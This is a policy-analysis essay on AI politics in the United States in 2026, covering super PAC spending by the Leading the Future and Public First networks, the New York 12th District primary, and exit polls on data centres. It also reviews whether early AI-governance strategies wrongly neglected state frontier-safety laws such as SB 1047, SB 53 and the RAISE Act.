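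If Utah's Republicans pass Fiefia's bill when he reintroduces it, despite White House opposition, it will be much harder to call frontier safety a Democratic cause. If they drop it again, only Democratic states will be writing frontier safety rules, though Republican voters may still tell pollsters they want them.

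## What did political spending on AI achieve in the 2026 elections?

Two rival networks of super PACs, both funded largely by the technology industry, spent about $80 million to $120 million on the 2026 elections, depending on the estimate. There is little evidence that they changed many results. Leading the Future, which wants a single, light set of federal rules for AI, spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act. He lost, but might have lost anyway. Public First, which wants stricter oversight, supported Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI Act. Both won seats in Congress in a year when Democrats did well nationally.

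### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake supported friendly candidates and spent more than $40 million against one critic, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Other politicians could see that they might face similar spending if they opposed the industry.

The Leading the Future network has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Leading the Future (2025) described its aim as a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework for AI", which in practice means federal preemption of state laws.

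The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the Leading the Future network $25 million (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. OpenAI stresses that it is independent of the network, though its head of global policy reportedly helped conceive it (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). By April 2026, Leading the Future claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

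Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First a few months later to oppose it. Their network consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Many of the other donors are anonymous.

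Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the company's first $20 million to influence federal elections. Reporters had assumed for months that Anthropic was paying for campaign advertisements. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) also reports a ban on using Anthropic's money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own to the network.

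Even with the restriction, Anthropic's gift could double Public First Action's campaign spending. US tax rules don't let a nonprofit of this kind make campaigning its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that campaigning must stay below half of its spending. With only $40 million from other donors, the group could spend just under $20 million on elections. If it also spent $40 million from Anthropic on public education, it could spend nearly all of the other donors' money on elections.

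The two networks disagree less about policy than their fights suggest. According to an article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both accept some safety rules and want to protect children online, and they disagree mainly over whether a federal standard should override state laws. Public First opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards, but it doesn't oppose every federal law.

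Meta created its own committees. One, the American Technology Excellence Project, aims partly to counter state regulation of AI, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Meta set up another for California elections. State races affect laws like SB 53 more directly than congressional races do, but they attracted much less attention. In June 2026, a group called Guardrails Alliance joined the other side, explicitly to counter Leading the Future and similar groups.

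Many of the advertisements barely mentioned AI. One from American Mission for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", and its only reference to technology was to investment that would "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). A group on the other side promoted Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, by quoting Trump's praise for her. Voters who liked these advertisements were not endorsing either network's policy on AI.

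### The primary in New York's 12th District

The 12th District covers much of Manhattan and is so heavily Democratic that whoever wins the party's primary effectively wins the seat. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Bores there. He was the only candidate it had opposed by the time of the primary. He lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow state Assembly member, by about 39% to 35%.

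Published totals for the AI money in the race range from $21 million to $27 million.

| Account | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge, from federal filings | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | $21.3 million |
| NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report | $8 million | $15 million | $23 million |
| Transformer | Over $8 million | Over $19 million | Over $27 million |

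Most of the gap exists because the accounts count different groups. Sledge counts only Leading the Future and Public First. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* adds two other groups that supported Bores. You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, and DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and people with links to the AI safety movement, spent $2.5 million.

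The remaining discrepancy is in how much Public First spent for Bores. Transformer reports that the group's Democratic arm spent a little over $13 million, which fits Sledge's total, while NDTV Profit reports $15 million. NDTV Profit got its national total for Public First from the group itself, so the higher figure may include costs that the filings don't list as spending for Bores.

By any of these counts, groups supporting Bores outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin. But former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed Lasher with at least $10 million. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that made at least $18 million against Bores, compared with about $19 million that outside groups spent for him. Spending on the two sides was roughly equal, so it is hard to argue that money alone decided the race.

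Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and for Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. When Leading the Future entered the race, the prediction market Kalshi gave Lasher a 61% chance of winning and Bores 10%. About a quarter of voters chose other candidates, including John F. Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg, who won 10.8%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*.

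The attack may even have helped Bores. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, observed that Bores was far from leading the field when Leading the Future picked him, and that becoming its first enemy boosted his campaign. The attack also brought him national press coverage and much of the $19 million. He trailed by nine points in an April poll, but by May the gap was four points or less in every poll, and he led in some. His chance of winning on Kalshi was 31% the day before the vote.

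Judging what Leading the Future achieved would require comparing the result with what would have happened if it had stayed out of the race. Bores would then have faced no attacks on his past work at Palantir, whose co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the network's donors. But he would also have had less money and publicity, and might have lost by more.

Even if the $8 million defeated him, the network gained little in policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take direction from either of them.

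The network was also trying to frighten other politicians, and the defeat of one well-known bill author could still do that. A state legislator who expects an $8 million campaign against her might decide not to introduce a bill, and nobody outside her office would know. The visible evidence, however, suggests that politicians were not deterred. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier law 13 days after the primary, and Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, attacked AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state Senate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he won in June; this was presumably the Republican primary.

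Leading the Future also lost some support because of the race. Brockman had planned to give a second $25 million but backed out after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself from it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The results in November

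Wiener won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed his SB 1047. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The money may not have decided the race, because Wiener already represented the city in the state Senate and voters knew him for much besides AI.

Rutinel won Colorado's 8th District, a seat that Republicans had narrowly won in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. His victory is good evidence that a candidate can win a competitive district while campaigning on AI regulation, but weaker evidence that the issue won him the seat, because Democrats took many similar districts that night.

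Two days after the election, NDTV Profit counted wins for 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported and 41 of the 48 Leading the Future supported. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. On 11 November the Associated Press called one of them, the Mississippi Senate race, for the Democrat Scott Colom over Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith, whom Leading the Future had supported, according to PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026). NDTV Profit didn't name the other race, so Leading the Future's candidates won either 41 or 42 of 48 races.

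Leading the Future's most expensive loss was in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network, spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Graham received 46.5% of the vote and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

House candidates Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana also lost after American Mission spent more than $500,000 backing each of them, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Guardrails Alliance had spent more than $1 million against Flint. It spent a similar amount against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who also lost. Think Big had endorsed Gomez but had not given him money.

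Spending totals, like the counts of winners, differ by source. Public First put its own spending at more than $63 million, and NDTV Profit put Leading the Future's at $54 million or more, for a combined total of at least $117 million. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. A group's own total can include polling, staff and state races that a tracker of federal races leaves out. Elon Musk spent over $445 million, far more than either network, though not mainly on AI policy.

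### Why the win rates prove little

Leading the Future's candidates won about 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. A simple example shows how little that comparison means. Suppose a donor supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 30% chance, and the donor's money has no effect on anyone. The expected number of winners is:

(40 × 0.98) + (8 × 0.30) ≈ 42

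Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money, about $10 million, on safe seats, according to Stan. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. The final share was probably a little higher, since the $4.8 million for Graham alone is about 6% of Tech Influence Watch's total. But the networks mostly stayed out of the races that decided who would control Congress.

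The national swing towards Democrats explains much of the rest. CBS News (2026) attributes the result to economic frustration and disapproval of Trump, and its exit poll also found majorities against his tariffs and the military action in Iran. Scott Colom won a Senate seat in Mississippi, which Trump had carried by nearly 23 points. The Korea Times' *Mississippi elects Democrat Scott Colom as state's first Black US senator* (2026) attributes his victory to the state's large Black population, discontent with the economy and mistakes by his opponent, Hyde-Smith.

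In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters had been punishing candidates for their links to Leading the Future, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. They don't seem to have, which suggests that a candidate's party mattered more than which network backed them.

The argument that the money had influence is strongest for primaries. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on the Bores race. Primary voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates, so advertisements can have more effect. Primary spending can also make sense in safe seats. Leading the Future chose several open seats that the party holding them was almost certain to keep, so the primary winner would probably go to Congress.

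In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points after American Mission spent $877,000 supporting his opponent, Flint. But Flint also had Trump's endorsement, which usually helps a great deal in a Republican primary. Flint then lost in November, so the network did not gain an ally in Congress from the race.

Researchers could learn more by comparing candidates the networks supported with unsupported candidates who had similar endorsements, earlier polls and other spending. A list of winners doesn't show how much the money helped, because the networks may have been good at picking candidates who were already ahead.

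Some winners may not act as their donors hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries in Congress, called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids".

Donors can still benefit from access to lawmakers, because it is much easier to stop a bill in Congress than to pass one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But his network also needs 60 votes, because it wants a federal law that overrides state laws. A friendly minority of senators could block a strict federal law, but it could not free AI companies from state laws such as California's.

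### What the exit polls measured

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in the same poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Other accounts describe the combined 56% as the share of voters influenced by "AI and data centers".

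People can object to a data centre next door because it uses a lot of electricity and water, without having any opinion on frontier models. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers, reports their August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

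The 56% figure is therefore good evidence that data centres had become a serious political issue, but not that voters chose candidates for their views on catastrophic risk. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres, including an outright ban in Ohio, but none of the measures regulated how a company trains or tests a model.

It is also unclear how many votes the issue of data centres changed. The Talking Points Memo researchers found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have helped Democrats, or voters who had already decided to support a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre nearby, but that Republicans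 still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

Politicians will act on what they think the election meant, whether or not polls support their interpretation. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. Carson thinks AI safety will be a test for politicians of both parties in 2028. Both men favour regulation, which gives them a reason to read the result this way, but Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, also concluded that her party's AI message had turned voters off.

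### The new balance in Washington and the states

Democrats will control both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027, with a House majority of at least 259 to 173. Wiener and Rutinel will be new members of that majority, so they will have to persuade committee leaders before they can write federal law. But they will know more than most of their colleagues about how state AI laws work.

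The change in the states may matter more for frontier AI. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats gained six governorships, giving them 30 and their first majority since 2011. Democrats also took full control of government in six more states. Only states under full Democratic control have passed frontier safety laws, so such laws could now plausibly pass in more states. However, many of this year's winners promised action on data centres and surveillance instead.

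Democrats also won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. These offices could bring more consumer protection suits like the ones against OpenAI. Iowa's office had already joined the August letter to OpenAI under a Republican, so the change of party may make little difference there.

Wiener's election also removes the author of SB 1047 and SB 53 from California's legislature. Other members, including Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Jerry McNerney, have written AI bills, but none has written a frontier safety bill that was signed into law. Fiefia, in Utah, plans to keep working on AI policy from the state Senate.

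## What did the early plans get wrong, and did it matter?

The early plans were right that the federal government has the most power over AI, but wrong to neglect the states. People worried about catastrophic risk still got laws through three state legislatures, though most of these people came from newer advocacy groups and learned state politics during their first big fight. An earlier start might have produced somewhat stronger laws. It might also have provoked a federal backlash sooner, and it could not have given states control over chip exports, the military or treaties.

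### The federal government as the key actor

This expectation was partly correct. Presidents used two of the ten tools that Fischer and colleagues listed in 2021. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers, and Trump's administration imposed export controls on Anthropic. But Congress passed no frontier safety law, so the lasting rules on developers came from the states.

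The claim was also hard to prove wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) expected the US government to matter "whether directly or indirectly", which would be true even if Congress did nothing and left the states to act.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, defended the federal focus in 2025. He argued that only Congress could reliably overrule the largest companies and make lasting rules, because a new president can cancel an executive order and Congress can override a state law. His group lobbied Congress for strict safety rules and held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed.

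Whether he was right depends largely on how likely Congress was to act. Suppose a federal law would reduce risk ten times as much as a state law, but has a 2% chance of passing within a few years, compared with 30% for the state law. If the state law is worth 1 unit, the expected values are:

- federal law: 10 × 0.02 = 0.2
- state law: 1 × 0.30 = 0.3

With these invented numbers, an advocate should work on the state law. If the chance of a federal law were 5%, the federal law would be worth 0.5 and she should work on that instead. Someone could reasonably have believed either figure in 2020.

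### State jobs and the California exception

Brundage's 2017 advice was also partly right. He said state jobs were mainly a way to gain experience, except perhaps in California. California did go first, but New York and Illinois followed. State office has also been good preparation for federal work, since Wiener and Rutinel are about to enter Congress, but their state bills mattered in their own right.

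Career advice was slow to change. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, compiled a guide to American policy careers from sources dated 2022 or earlier. A footnote excluded state governments, "such as the California state government". It also excluded Britain and the European Union, so the writers were limiting their subject, not claiming that states were unimportant. Still, the guide directed readers to Congress, federal fellowships and Washington think tanks.

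80,000 Hours revised its 2019 guide in July 2023, two months before Wiener outlined his first frontier bill. It estimated how much influence an official might have by dividing the federal government's discretionary budget by the number of people at each level, which gave hundreds of millions of dollars a year for each political appointee. 80,000 Hours called this a very rough measure and noted that governments can do a great deal without spending money. A state looks weak by this measure, although it can require a company to publish a safety framework at almost no public cost.

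By November 2025 the advice had changed. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* lists state governments among the five kinds of institution where it thinks people can do the most about AI. It argues that there are fewer ways to block a bill in the many legislatures that one party controls, and that a capable adviser can have unusual influence where staffs are small. The guide still says federal work has a "higher ceiling" and warns that Congress can override the states.

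80,000 Hours published its new guide after Newsom had signed SB 53, so it was responding to events. The guide listed California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington as the most promising states for AI policy. It did not list Illinois, which enacted the third frontier law eight months later, so it is still hard to predict which state will matter next.

### Did adaptable experts pay off?

Dafoe predicted in 2020 that detailed plans for international control of AI would fail, and that trained people with access to decision-makers would be more useful. Applied to domestic law, his prediction was partly right. Experts helped write the state bills, but few of the people who led the work came from the early governance programmes.

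| Bill | Legislator | Main outside groups | Connection to the early governance programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Scott Wiener | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Indirect, through ideas such as compute thresholds |
| SB 53 | Scott Wiener | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Brundage and Anderljung reviewed the report behind it; a former Oxford researcher co-founded one sponsor |
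| RAISE Act | Alex Bores | Encode argued for it | Indirect, especially after New York adopted SB 53's wording |

Accounts differ on who wrote SB 1047. Nathan Calvin, who worked on it for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that Wiener became interested by talking to people in San Francisco. Wiener first published a statement of intent, then worked out the technical details with help from three outside groups. The policy writer Dean Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, claimed that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name". Both accounts could be true if Wiener chose the aims and outsiders wrote much of the text, and neither gives the Oxford researchers a leading role.

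The newer groups had different origins. Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, is a machine-learning researcher. Encode began in 2020 as a campaign by teenagers against a California ballot measure on using algorithms in bail decisions, so it had experience of state politics from the start. The clearest personal link to the early programmes is Nick Beckstead, a former research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Longterm Wiki, a weak source because it is machine-written, lists him as co-founder and chief executive of the Secure AI Project.

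Bores relied more on his own background in computer science. He told City & State New York (2025) that the major AI companies had each seen one or two drafts of the RAISE Act. According to Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, he also studied the criticism of SB 1047. His early draft left out SB 1047's new board, its public computing cluster and the shutdown requirement that had alarmed supporters of open-weight models.

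The early researchers had more influence through their ideas. Ball, who was criticising them, wrote that legislators turned to groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI after ChatGPT appeared because they were "the only ones who showed up". He saw their influence in the compute threshold in Biden's executive order. SB 1047 used the same threshold, and Calvin said the bill also took its three risk categories from the order. The later state laws kept the threshold.

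Dafoe's model worked better in Washington. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a few months after he left. How much he contributed to the restrictions is not public, but the early plans had recommended putting people in jobs like his.

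Green-Lowe's account of 2023 is evidence against the other half of Dafoe's advice. He argues that Congress was briefly ready to act that spring, after warnings from Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman, but that the AI safety movement had no concrete policy to offer and no political network to promote one. His group started that June with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. A draft bill would have put the movement in a better position, though Congress might still have done nothing.

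A draft bill is a kind of plan, and in domestic politics it can be useful even if it fails. Wiener's first bill was vetoed, but he reused parts of it in SB 53, and other legislators then borrowed from SB 53. Dafoe would probably agree, since he valued planning as preparation even when he expected the plan to fail. His estimate that written answers made up only about a fifth of the value of governance research looks too low for legislation, where legislators used one text in three states and in a bill in Congress.

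### Expertise and party conflict

The fourth expectation was wrong. It held that AI risk would be mainly a matter for experts and much less one of party conflict. This was more an assumption than a forecast, since Dafoe had asked whether AI regulation might become a campaign issue. Experts were involved at every stage, but they disagreed, and politicians chose which of them to believe.

*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) is the retrospective closest to the early researchers' outlook. It argues that both sides of the SB 1047 debate should have been clearer about how likely and how soon they expected harm, and how much of a burden they would accept to prevent it. It also recommends keeping the bill's basic approach, in which companies choose their own methods but must meet a legal minimum and let others check their work. Wiener did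 much of this in SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the later bills' emphasis on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

Supporters of the bill gave a more political explanation. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten post based on anonymous accounts from the campaign, argues that opponents won because they had spent decades building influence. It singles out Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election and apparently lobbied against the bill. The post doesn't prove that Conway changed Newsom's mind, but a campaign with few long-standing ties to the governor was at a disadvantage, however good its technical advice was.

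The post also mentions a woman who explained AI risk to a state senator, apparently Wiener, and had not known until then that states had senators. This is only an anecdote, but a movement that had planned to work in the states would probably have sent someone better prepared.

Astral Codex Ten also used share prices to test the claim that SB 1047 would devastate the industry. A prediction market had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised AI stocks by about a third of the damage investors expected from it. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5% on average, the same as the wider technology market. This is decent evidence that the bill would not have devastated those four companies. But if investors had expected a 2% loss, the veto would have added only about 0.7%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily changes. The test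 also could not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares.

Ball blamed one-party rule in Sacramento and contrasted it with the Senate's AI Insight Forums, where he thought more than 150 people with different views had calmed Congress down. This oversimplifies California, because Democrats fought one another over SB 1047 and the opponents won. The forums led to no frontier safety law, which Ball counted as a success but supporters of regulation would call a failure.

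After the veto, Ball suggested splitting the bill into smaller parts, such as whistleblower protection and transparency. Astral Codex Ten doubted that this would win over any opponents, since the industry had ignored earlier concessions. Both views were partly right. SB 53 combined those two parts and became law with Anthropic's support, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed the Chamber of Progress as an opponent, and three other business groups opposed the bill unless amended.

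Party conflict came later and grew partly out of the state laws. The American Mind's *We Shouldn't Let Blue States Dictate Our AI Policy* presents California's influence as a partisan grievance. A writer in 2020 could hardly have predicted from public opinion which side each party would take, because in 2021 Republicans were still more worried about AI than Democrats were.

### Changes in funding

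Money is harder to trace than advice. Ball reported that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. The center created its lobbying arm after policymakers, including Wiener, asked for help, so Wiener's interest came before the lobbying arm.

Ball also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded California housing groups allied with Wiener, and suggested that this helped explain Wiener's views on AI. That is weak evidence, since agreeing about housing gives a politician little reason to regulate AI models.

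According to Green-Lowe, political work was still short of money in 2025. He wrote that his group would close within 30 days without new donors, and urged people worried about AI to fund more advocacy and less research. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his group's difficulties were real.

In 2026, Anthropic gave Public First Action four times what Ball said the Center for AI Safety had received from Open Philanthropy. Funding has clearly moved towards politics, but there is little sign that it has moved from federal to state work, since most of the visible election spending went to congressional races.

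### Would an earlier start in the states have helped?

Earlier work in the states could have prevented some of SB 1047's problems. Wiener defended a perjury clause and a new regulator for months before dropping both, and experienced drafters might have left them out from the start. Advocates could also have met Newsom and his donors before needing anything from them. A better bill might have kept its audits or its ban on unreasonably risky releases, though Newsom's dislike of strict duties makes it doubtful that the ban would have survived.

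A weak state law can also have lasting effects when other legislators copy it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) opposes using the California law as the national model and cites the California working group's warning that transparency alone is not enough. The FRONTIER Act goes further than SB 53, so the weaker state law has not yet prevented a stronger federal proposal.

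Some Republicans might have been willing to help. Edward Ra, a Republican in the New York Assembly, told a reporter in early 2025 that he had no general problem with requiring safety plans, though he had not seen Bores's draft. Blackburn and Fiefia later defended state laws against their own party's leaders. If advocates had found Republican authors for frontier bills by 2022, before Trump took a side, some might have stayed committed, or they might have given in to the White House, as Fiefia did when he withdrew his bill.

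There is a good case on the other side. Grillaert, Kennedy and Okolo (2025), in *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum*, warned that states might create a patchwork of rules, weaken American diplomacy on AI, and be less able to resist industry pressure. Newsom's veto supports the warning about pressure. Green-Lowe noted that Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the entire civil division of California's justice department cost $20 million. The Federation of American Scientists says that states lack the AI expertise to carry out the laws they are passing, though training people for state government would have been one way to fix that.

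Earlier bills could also have led to an earlier push for preemption. Calvin thought many opponents of SB 1047 cared less about its details than about stopping other states from copying it. A wave of state bills in 2021 would have given them a reason to go to Congress before the public had used ChatGPT and begun to worry. Supporters of the bills would have had fewer allies, and a moratorium like the one proposed in 2025 might have done better.

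An early law might also have become outdated. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. If legislators had set a threshold ten times higher, to cover only much larger models, it would have been roughly a thirtieth of SB 53's. By 2026 the law would have covered many ordinary models unless the legislature had kept updating it.

The states would have lacked the powers that mattered most to the early writers, whatever laws they passed. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Bores and legislators from other states asked AI companies to agree to slow development until safety research caught up, with independent checks, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. They were responding to something close to the race problem Dafoe described in 2018. But they could only ask, and they had no way to bring China into such an agreement. If Matheny and others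 like him had gone to Sacramento instead of Washington, the country might have had a better SB 1047 but weaker chip controls.

### What could they have known in 2020?

By 2020 California's record on car emissions and privacy was public, and Brundage had noticed the state's influence three years earlier. Nobody could have known that ChatGPT would make AI a political issue in late 2022, that a San Francisco senator would take an interest in it, or that Trump would return to office and fight the state laws.

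Dafoe had a reason to include the states even without knowing any of this. His 2020 essay contrasted a future in which one superintelligent system decides everything with one in which AI spreads through society like electricity. Existing institutions matter more in the second future, and state legislatures are among them. He couldn't tell which future was more likely, so he wanted a "broad and diverse portfolio" of work. Two or three people could have followed Sacramento and Albany and got to know a few legislators from each party, and the field could still have sent most of its people to Washington.
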